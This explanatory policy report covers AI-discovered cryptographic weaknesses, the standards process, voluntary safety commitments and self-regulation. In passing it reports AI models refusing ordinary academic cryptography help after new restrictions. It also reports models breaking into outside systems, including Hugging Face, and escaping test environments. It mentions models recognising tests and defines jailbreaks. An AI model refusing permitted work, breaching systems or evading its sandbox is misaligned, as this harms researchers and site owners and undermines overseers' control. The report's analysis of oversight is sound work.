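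Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI tried to calm things on 5 December with a joint statement. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. According to the companies, the post-quantum standards did not share these weaknesses, and the public faced no immediate threat. The companies had consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

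They did not mention a pause. Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks before to stop their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters' sources later said the NSA was also considering broader rules, under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit what customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

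The NSA disputed the reports, saying on 8 December that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts of a pause come from anonymous sources, but several news organisations reported it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". The agency probably asked for a pause, but it is less clear how far each company complied or could have refused.

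### Should the research have stopped too?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on cryptography, argued that week for continuing the research and disclosing discoveries carefully. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) says that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. It adds that a pause in America would not stop foreign researchers, and that American defenders would learn of the next weakness later than they could have. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument in their statement, even as they announced their own restrictions.

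Researchers at two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others could do the same, though the companies did not say whether they had found the same ones. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the NSA's effort would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

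Intelligence officials worried instead that China could steal the work from the laboratories, which are responsible for their own security. American research would then speed up the attacks it was supposed to prevent. This fear is reasonable, and it justifies keeping the findings on secure machines and limiting who can see them. It justifies stopping the research only if the laboratories cannot protect it and other countries would be slow to make the same findings on their own. There is not enough public evidence to establish either condition.

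There is a stronger case for withholding the details than for pausing the research. A replacement for the weak systems already exists, but installing it takes time. Because the warning was public, defenders know they need to start, and keeping the details secret gives them more time to finish. Pausing the research doesn't speed up installation, and it may leave the government unsure how much time remains.

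The restrictions also affected people outside the companies. In the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but reports that AI models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research that the models would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs fears that the NSA could gain the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for a technology policy think tank, Castro (2026) argues that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. According to one of Reuters' sources, some foreign cryptographers might even have their own results classified and lose the right to read them.

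### Early plans, scarce experts and secret decisions

A review like Stanford's could not have predicted the cryptography findings, because the companies came across them while testing what new models could do. But the companies could still have agreed before the tests whom to tell, what to withhold and how to warn the public. Private talks had been under way since the summer, yet the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies expected. Officials and companies spent the following days explaining it. A prepared announcement that separated the published attack from the unpublished weaknesses would have prevented much of the confusion without revealing anything to an attacker.

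Such plans need people who can judge the results, and few people can. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on the July findings, explains that some attacks are easy to check because anyone can run the code to see whether it works. Subtler results are harder to check. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but often only a human expert can confirm that the theorem means what its authors think it means. Outside cryptographers could do this checking for the lattice papers Anthropic published, but for the unpublished findings the public has to rely on what the companies and the government say.

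VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff for such a crisis. But it is also the country's main code-breaking agency, so if it sees every new weakness first, it may be tempted to keep some for its own use. The public would have no way to find out. The NSA's skills justify involving it, but not letting it decide alone.

The problem extends beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks the government's approach looks smart. He may be right, but outsiders cannot tell a well-founded rejection from a mistaken or political one. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) adds that the agency's legal authority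 to restrict the research at all is unclear. When a company disagrees with the NSA in private, outside scientists cannot weigh in. In the bird flu case, the biosecurity board gave its advice in public, where scientists could dispute it, and changed its mind within months.

Some secrecy is unavoidable while the old encryption remains in use, but officials could make the process more accountable without revealing any weaknesses. They could appoint cryptographers from outside the agency and the companies, give them clearance to see the findings, and let them challenge each decision to withhold one. They could also set a date to reconsider publication, perhaps in the second half of 2027, when OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have replaced their own vulnerable systems. And they could publish how many findings they are withholding and how many models they have stopped, as Google's Project Zero publishes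 its counts of repaired and unrepaired flaws.

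## How are AI safety standards written, and what gives them force?

Most AI safety standards describe how a company should organise its work, and committees usually take years to agree on them. Few are as exact as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the post-quantum cryptography standards that Anthropic's lattice attack failed to break. NIST chose these methods through an open competition that began in 2016 and published the specifications in 2024, so engineers anywhere can build the same methods and test whether they built them correctly.

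### From proposal to publication

Many of these committees belong to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. The two organizations run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. According to ISO, it dates from 2017 and has its secretariat at the American National Standards Institute. At the end of 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating countries and six published standards. iTeh's catalogue, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, listed 45 standards by April 2026.

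The stages below come from *Opplæringstrinn II*, Standard Norge's training course for committee members, which gives a limit of 36 months for the whole process.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members decide whether the work is worth starting | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A small group of experts writes a text | No vote |
| Committee draft | Countries on the committee comment | 8 weeks |
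| Enquiry | All national bodies comment and vote | 12 weeks, after 8 for translation |
| Final approval | Countries vote again, though committees usually skip this | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | No vote |

ISO applies two tests at the enquiry stage. At least two-thirds of the committee's participating countries that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. If 36 participating countries vote and nobody else does, the first test requires 24 votes in favour, but the second allows only nine against, so the draft needs 27 in favour. Ten countries could therefore block the standard, which pushes drafters towards wording that almost everyone can accept. In Europe's similar process, experts sometimes settle a dispute by leaving the disputed material out, according to Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) in *Standard Setting*.

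### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. An organisation has to decide which activities the system covers, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. The standard is open to both a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and a laboratory that trains frontier models.

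A company that wants certification hires a certification body, since ISO does not certify anyone itself. The body's auditors read documents, interview staff and check samples of records. In 2025, SC 42 added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certification bodies, as the European Trade Union Confederation noted in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

A certificate is evidence that the company has a working system within the scope it chose. It provides little information about any particular model, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limits on a model's capabilities and no test that a model must pass. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, fifteen months before it held back Claude Mythos Preview. A customer could infer from the certificate that Anthropic had a routine for assessing such a model, but not how well the model could break into computers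 or whether its safeguards would work.

The European Union has decided that ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough for its AI law, the AI Act. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission wrote that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what a management system is for. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, while the Act means the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risk competently in ISO's sense and still put job applicants or patients at risk of harm.

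### How a European standard gets legal weight

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, which comment and vote on texts drafted by the organisations' joint AI committee, JTC 21. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission approves, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect.

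If a company shows that its product meets the standard, authorities and courts must presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof, because an authority that disagrees has to disprove compliance.

The presumption is valuable because the law is vague. Article 9 of the Act requires a high-risk system's remaining risk to be "acceptable". A company selling software that screens job applicants could interpret that word on its own and hope regulators agree. A standard could instead specify who should judge the risk, which methods to use and which hazards to check. Companies can still ignore the standard and prove compliance another way.

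The Commission's request covers ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management, all for high-risk uses such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It points developers of those models to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. Europe's largest AI standards project therefore applies more to systems built with frontier models than to the models themselves.

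### Why the standards were late, and what the delay did to the law

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025.

The request came more than a year before the EU published the final Act, so the experts began writing standards for a law that was still changing. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. Pouget and colleagues add that European standards bodies had also struggled to deliver on time for medical devices and radio equipment, which suggests that the novelty of AI only partly explains the difficulties.

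In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They allowed a draft to skip its final vote if the enquiry vote was positive, and asked for small groups of active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. Some working group members objected.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only one of the standards to have been finished. It is the replacement the Commission wanted for ISO/IEC 42001. Experts agreed on a draft on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until January. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

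Lawmakers postponed some of the Act's rules because the standards were not ready. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission first proposed delaying the rules until standards and other support were ready. Under the proposal, the first group would apply by 2 December 2027 and the second by 2 August 2028, even if the support was still missing. The 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, dropped the link to the standards and made those two dates the fixed start dates.

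Fixed dates help companies plan, since the start of the rules no longer depends on when a committee finishes its work. But the dates only help if the standards arrive well before them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argued that the EU had merely bought itself time.

The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. In October it proposed wider reforms to European standard-setting, including clearer deadlines and rules on when to use common specifications. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time from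 six years to four, which is about as long as ChatGPT has existed.

### Quicker routes

A single agency can move faster than a committee of countries. NIST asked for ideas on an AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021, published drafts for comment and issued the final version in January 2023. Its staff decided what to change, without a vote. The framework groups an organisation's tasks under four headings: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could hurt), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It does not certify companies against the framework, and each company decides how much of it to use.

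Because the framework is adopted without a vote, it is also easier for a government to rewrite than an ISO standard, which no single government could edit alone. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests models for the government, began its AI Agent Standards Initiative to help industry develop standards, support open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research agents' security and identity. Identity is a good candidate for a standard because engineers can specify how an agent placing an order or opening a file should prove whom it is acting for and what that person has allowed, then test whether a product follows the specification. Nobody can yet specify as precisely how an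 agent should behave once it has permission.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, built a shared test instead. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, sends a chatbot thousands of risky requests in twelve categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Other AI models judge whether each answer is safe. MLCommons publishes some of the requests for practice and keeps others secret so that developers cannot simply train on the test.

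Most of its grades compare a chatbot with reference models. If the reference gives 120 unsafe answers to 12,000 requests, a chatbot that gives between 60 and 180 earns "Good", one that gives fewer than 60 earns "Very Good", and one that gives more than 360 earns "Poor". Only the top grade has an absolute limit, of one unsafe answer in a thousand, and no system met it at launch. A company can use the grades to compare suppliers, but a "Very Good" chatbot might still have given 50 unsafe answers, and the grade does not show whether any of them would have helped a competent attacker.

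### How a voluntary text becomes hard to ignore

The presumption of conformity is the strongest way for a law to reward following a standard, but American states have found weaker ones. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, without making them follow any particular one. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided that it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar recognised framework. (A company that discovers the violation through testing has a defence without following any framework.)

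Buyers can go further than legislators, because a supplier that wants the contract has to accept its terms. The US Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security publication that isn't binding by itself. A government that buys AI models could likewise require developers to meet a safety standard. The government's leverage would depend on how much the developer needed the sale, and the largest developers have many other customers.

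Insurers can set conditions too. In 1894 American fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, and its mark later became a normal requirement for many products. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is trying something similar with AI agents. It helped create a standard, AIUC-1, and links insurance to audits against it. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as an agent giving a wrong refund, because insurers can learn from claims which precautions reduce losses, whereas they have no such record for an AI catastrophe.

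Courts can give a standard force after an accident. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a recognised standard is evidence of what careful companies do. A developer that ignored it would have to explain why. But following a standard is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may take less care than it should. An AI developer could likewise lose a case despite meeting a weak standard.

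All these routes can give a bad standard as much force as a good one, so how a standard is written and what it measures deserve as much attention as who enforces it.

### Do companies control the committees?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies. Only 23 came from universities and 13 from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

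The two results are closer than they sound, and could differ only because one counts self-employed consultants as business interests and the other counts them as independents. Neither measures influence, which can also depend on resources: a large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for years, while a charity may have one person covering several committees.

Other groups do have some power. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. Such organisations can help write and comment on drafts, but CEN-CENELEC (2026) lists them only as observers in the technical committees. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all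 their work on standards. The Commission accepts that cost and slow procedures still hold these organisations back.

The Commission defends industry's role in drafting standards by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to have engineers write a logging format, but weaker reasons to let their employers shape what counts as an acceptable risk to other people.

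Outsiders cannot settle the argument because the committee does not publish its members' employers. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even it could see only which national body had appointed each expert. It also argued that drafts are not law until they appear in the Official Journal, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important issues remained, since harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights.

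The European Ombudsman's inquiry ended in November. The public case record for the European Commission's reply shows that she found no maladministration. The headline of her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates that she still asked for more openness. CEN and CENELEC have a commercial reason to protect draft standards because they sell the standards. That reason doesn't apply to a list of experts and their employers, and publishing one would let people check the competing counts.

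### Can a well-run process miss a dangerous model?

A company can follow every step of a management standard and still release a dangerous model, because compliance depends on whether the company assessed the danger, not on whether the assessment was correct. For example, the paperwork may look complete even if nobody thought to test whether the model could help with biological weapons.

Food regulators set numerical limits. Experts can decide how many parts per million of lead are acceptable in a food, and any competent laboratory can then test a sample. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the AI Act's drafters can produce similar numbers, because AI systems vary too much and nobody has decades of experience with them. The standards will instead depend on expert judgement.

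Process requirements are still useful if they are specific. A standard could require a developer to test each new model for a list of dangers before release, record how hard the testers tried to get dangerous behaviour out of it, and give a named manager the power to stop the launch. An auditor could check all of this, and a court could use the records after an accident. A requirement to "manage risk appropriately" gives the auditor much less to check. Even a specific standard would catch only the dangers on its list, so someone would have to keep adding new ones, and in less time than ISO's usual three years.

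### Is it too early to standardise the tests?

A low score may mean only that the model recognised the test or that the testers did not try hard enough. If a standard set a pass mark now, developers would aim for it, and regulators might keep accepting it after better tests appeared. Waiting also has a drawback, because companies that each use their own tests produce results that nobody can compare.

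SC 42 has partly allowed for this by making its documents on AI testing technical specifications, a lighter type of publication that ISO uses when a subject is still developing and reviews sooner than a full standard. In November 2025, an overview of AI testing and a specification on verification were close to publication. Two others, on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and on judging the answers of text-generating models, were still in development, though they are the closest to how people test frontier models.

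Standards for reporting test results can be written sooner than standards that set a pass mark, because they do not require agreement on how much danger is acceptable. Developers could agree to state which version of a model they tested, which tools it had, how many attempts they allowed, who scored the answers and whether the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Outside experts could then see when two reassuring scores came from very different amounts of effort, and a committee would have the data it needs to set a sensible limit.

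## Do AI companies keep the safety promises they make together?

AI companies can agree on safety measures much faster than a standards committee can. On 21 July 2023, seven of them made eight safety commitments to the White House. Five days later, four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety together. In September 2026, six companies signed another joint promise at the White House. Nobody can fine a company for breaking these promises, so their value depends on what the companies do afterwards and how much of it outsiders can see.

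### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three tasks: working out good safety practices, supporting research, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a documented record of safety work, and intends to contribute. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's annual report lists a board of six people, one from each member company and none from outside. Its home page names only the four founders, so it is unclear whether Amazon and Meta still belong. Neither list includes Nvidia, Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

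The Frontier Model Forum's revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, a small fraction of the cost of developing one leading model. It spends much of its effort on guidance about biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and the safety frameworks that companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write. In biology, for example, it proposed sorting test results into those a company should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts, and those it should keep private. The Forum's *Publications* lists newer guidance on reporting incidents (May 2026) and securing AI agents (June 2026).

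The founders and several philanthropic donors also set up the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that pays outside researchers. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant supported a 322-question test on practical problems in virus research, which safety teams, regulators and academics can use to see how much help a model would give. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum now runs the fund, so a body governed by the developers manages money for research into the dangers of their models.

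### How the companies share warnings

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as "jailbreaks", which are requests worded so that the model ignores its safety rules. Threats are people who might steal or tamper with a model, or methods they might use. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a nerve agent.

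If one member discovers a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can warn the others, who can try the same prompt on their own models and fix any that are vulnerable. Without the warning, each company might learn of the flaw only after someone had misused it. But companies may worry that exchanging confidential information with rivals could break competition law. Ee and O'Brien suggested in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the White House's 2023 support for sharing might ease that worry.

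Only the members signed this agreement, although the Forum is also meant to include governments and civil society. The annual report describes the kinds of information that members share, but not how many warnings they have exchanged or how recipients responded. The Forum published a progress update on the arrangement in February 2026. The most useful measure of progress would be the number of warnings that led to a fix. Companies can disclose that number without describing the flaws.

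### What the companies promised in 2023

The seven companies that went to the White House in July 2023 were the Forum's four founders, Amazon, Meta and a start-up called Inflection. Eight more signed in September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models by red teaming, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
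- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Where a promise mentioned particular models, the July text applied it only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If the frontier moves with each new release, a company whose models always trailed it would never have had to test them under that text. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one.

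The promise to test had a larger gap. As Ee and O'Brien pointed out, the companies did not say how the results would affect their decision to release a model. A company could find that its model was good at planning cyberattacks and release it anyway without breaking the promise.

### How sixteen companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had kept its promises by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that the answer was yes, so it earned nothing if the researchers found no relevant document. News reports and leaks did not count as evidence.

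Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers. They settled their disagreements with the rest of the team. Two people guessing at random between yes and no would agree about half the time, so the wording of the promises evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

The average company earned just over half of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with four. The results also varied widely from one promise to another:

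| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

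Every company described what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Far fewer showed that they had taken steps that cost money or gave outsiders information.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Some of the zeros may be harmless, since several of the companies develop few models of their own and a detailed account of security could help a thief. But for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have said more.

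### Does joining the Forum make a company keep its word?

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the time had the highest scores, averaging 74 per cent. The other ten averaged about 40 per cent. The Forum's published guidance may have helped, but there are other explanations. The Forum admits only companies with a documented record of safety work, and the researchers counted documents. Its members are also mostly large companies with staff to write such documents.

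The scoring slightly favoured members. One of the 30 points was for taking part in a forum that shares information about risks, and most companies that earned it did so by belonging to the Forum. That accounts for only about three percentage points of the gap. The date of signing could also matter, because the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. But signing early did not guarantee a high score, since Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37 per cent.

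### Disclosure and conduct

These scores mostly measure what companies disclosed, and only indirectly what they did. The exceptions are the seven of the 30 questions that cover public reporting, since the companies had promised to publish that information. The companies had not promised to publish evidence that they kept their other promises, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without saying so.

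A high score can mislead too. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when a company also did something that worked against it. OpenAI had the highest total, but in September 2026 the New York Times reported that its leaders had dismissed staff warnings about safety, and that its models broke into other organisations' systems some months later, as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts. Those events came after the period that the researchers scored, so they do not make the score wrong. They are the kind of conduct that a company's own publications are unlikely to reveal. (OpenAI had in fact missed the point for empowering its trust and safety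 teams.)

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have tested its models anyway. Earlier, in 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang and colleagues found broadly the same, although both assessments relied on the companies' own accounts.

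Wang and colleagues trace much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments. Many were vague. A promise to protect children, for example, could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use chatbots. Companies in very different businesses signed the same list, so some promised to protect model weights when they had few to protect. Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises. The researchers recommend that each future commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that commitments apply only to companies for which they make sense and require a public progress report, for example after six months.

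### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and President Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed earlier commitments in 2023, did not sign. The document followed several incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

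The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
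2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

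The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the document creates no legal duties and sets no penalties.

This design improves on the 2023 commitments by providing for an outside check on the company's controls and making particular directors responsible for acting on the results. But the auditor assesses whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. For example, an auditor could confirm that staff asked each model all 20 of the company's questions about biological weapons and recorded the answers honestly, even if a competent test would need 2,000. ISO's management standard has the same weakness. The four layers also set no deadline, do not require the company to publish the auditor's findings, and leave open whether a bad finding would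 delay a release.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters think the companies' own interests will make the accord work. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the companies would police one another because a serious failure would put their businesses at risk. He also said that the models' complexity makes them hard for outsiders to examine. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the document set expectations and that the companies' leaders would provide oversight and transparency. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono, at the Cato Institute, welcomed the accord with reservations.

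Two of those who signed, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, more modestly called the pact "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the signing, 73 per cent of Americans polled worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

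Trump is right that a failure can be expensive for a company, but the public would still suffer much of the harm from a large accident. Companies would also need to see one another's controls to police one another, and they have no right to do so under the four layers. British and American government testers have already shown that outsiders can examine models usefully.

### Have the signatories complied?

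In early December 2026, the Joint Commitment was only ten weeks old. It was too early to score companies' compliance as Wang and colleagues did for the first signatories of the 2023 commitments, 17 months after they signed. A score would also need a baseline, because a company that already had internal controls and an outside evaluator could meet much of the Joint Commitment without changing anything.

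Outsiders can't see whether an internal team has real power, but a company can easily name its outside auditor and the directors on its committee. Those names are the simplest early evidence to ask for. Auditors' reports would be stronger evidence, especially if they described problems and how the company responded.

Lawsuits may reveal more than the promise does, because a court can order a company to produce internal documents, while nothing in the four layers gives the public access to them. OpenAI faces a class action in California after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs allege that the break-in violated the state's computer fraud law.

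### What makes a promise checkable

An outsider can check a promise if it names an action, a date and the evidence that would show success or failure. Someone independent also needs enough access to judge that evidence, and has to be free to publish an unfavourable result. The promises of 2023 and 2026 could be rewritten along these lines:

| What the companies promised | A version that outsiders could check |
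|---|---|
| Protect unreleased weights (2023) | By a set date, an outside security firm tries to steal the weights. The company publishes the result once it has repaired any weakness. |
| Share information about risks (2023) | Every six months the company publishes how many warnings it sent and received, and how many led to a repair. |
| Have an outsider assess the controls (2026) | The company names the auditor, who publishes the criteria, the conclusion and a description of what the company let them see. |
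| Have a board committee oversee repairs (2026) | The company names the directors and publishes how many of the auditor's findings remain unresolved after 90 days. |

None of these versions requires a company to reveal how to attack its systems. Someone would still have to collect the results and compare companies. The self-regulator that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might do this.

Companies can also make a promise legally binding without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework, and a developer that wrote the four layers into its framework would face civil penalties if it then ignored them.

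## Could the AI industry regulate itself as Wall Street brokers do?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Federal law requires brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it, although people call it a self-regulator. The AI companies' plan had no such law or supervisor when journalists described it in September 2026.

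### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities in the United States. FINRA had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*, and their fees fund it. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

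FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and staff supervision. Minor changes take effect when FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A complete rewrite must first go through public comment and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff examine member firms and monitor billions of market events a day. They can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

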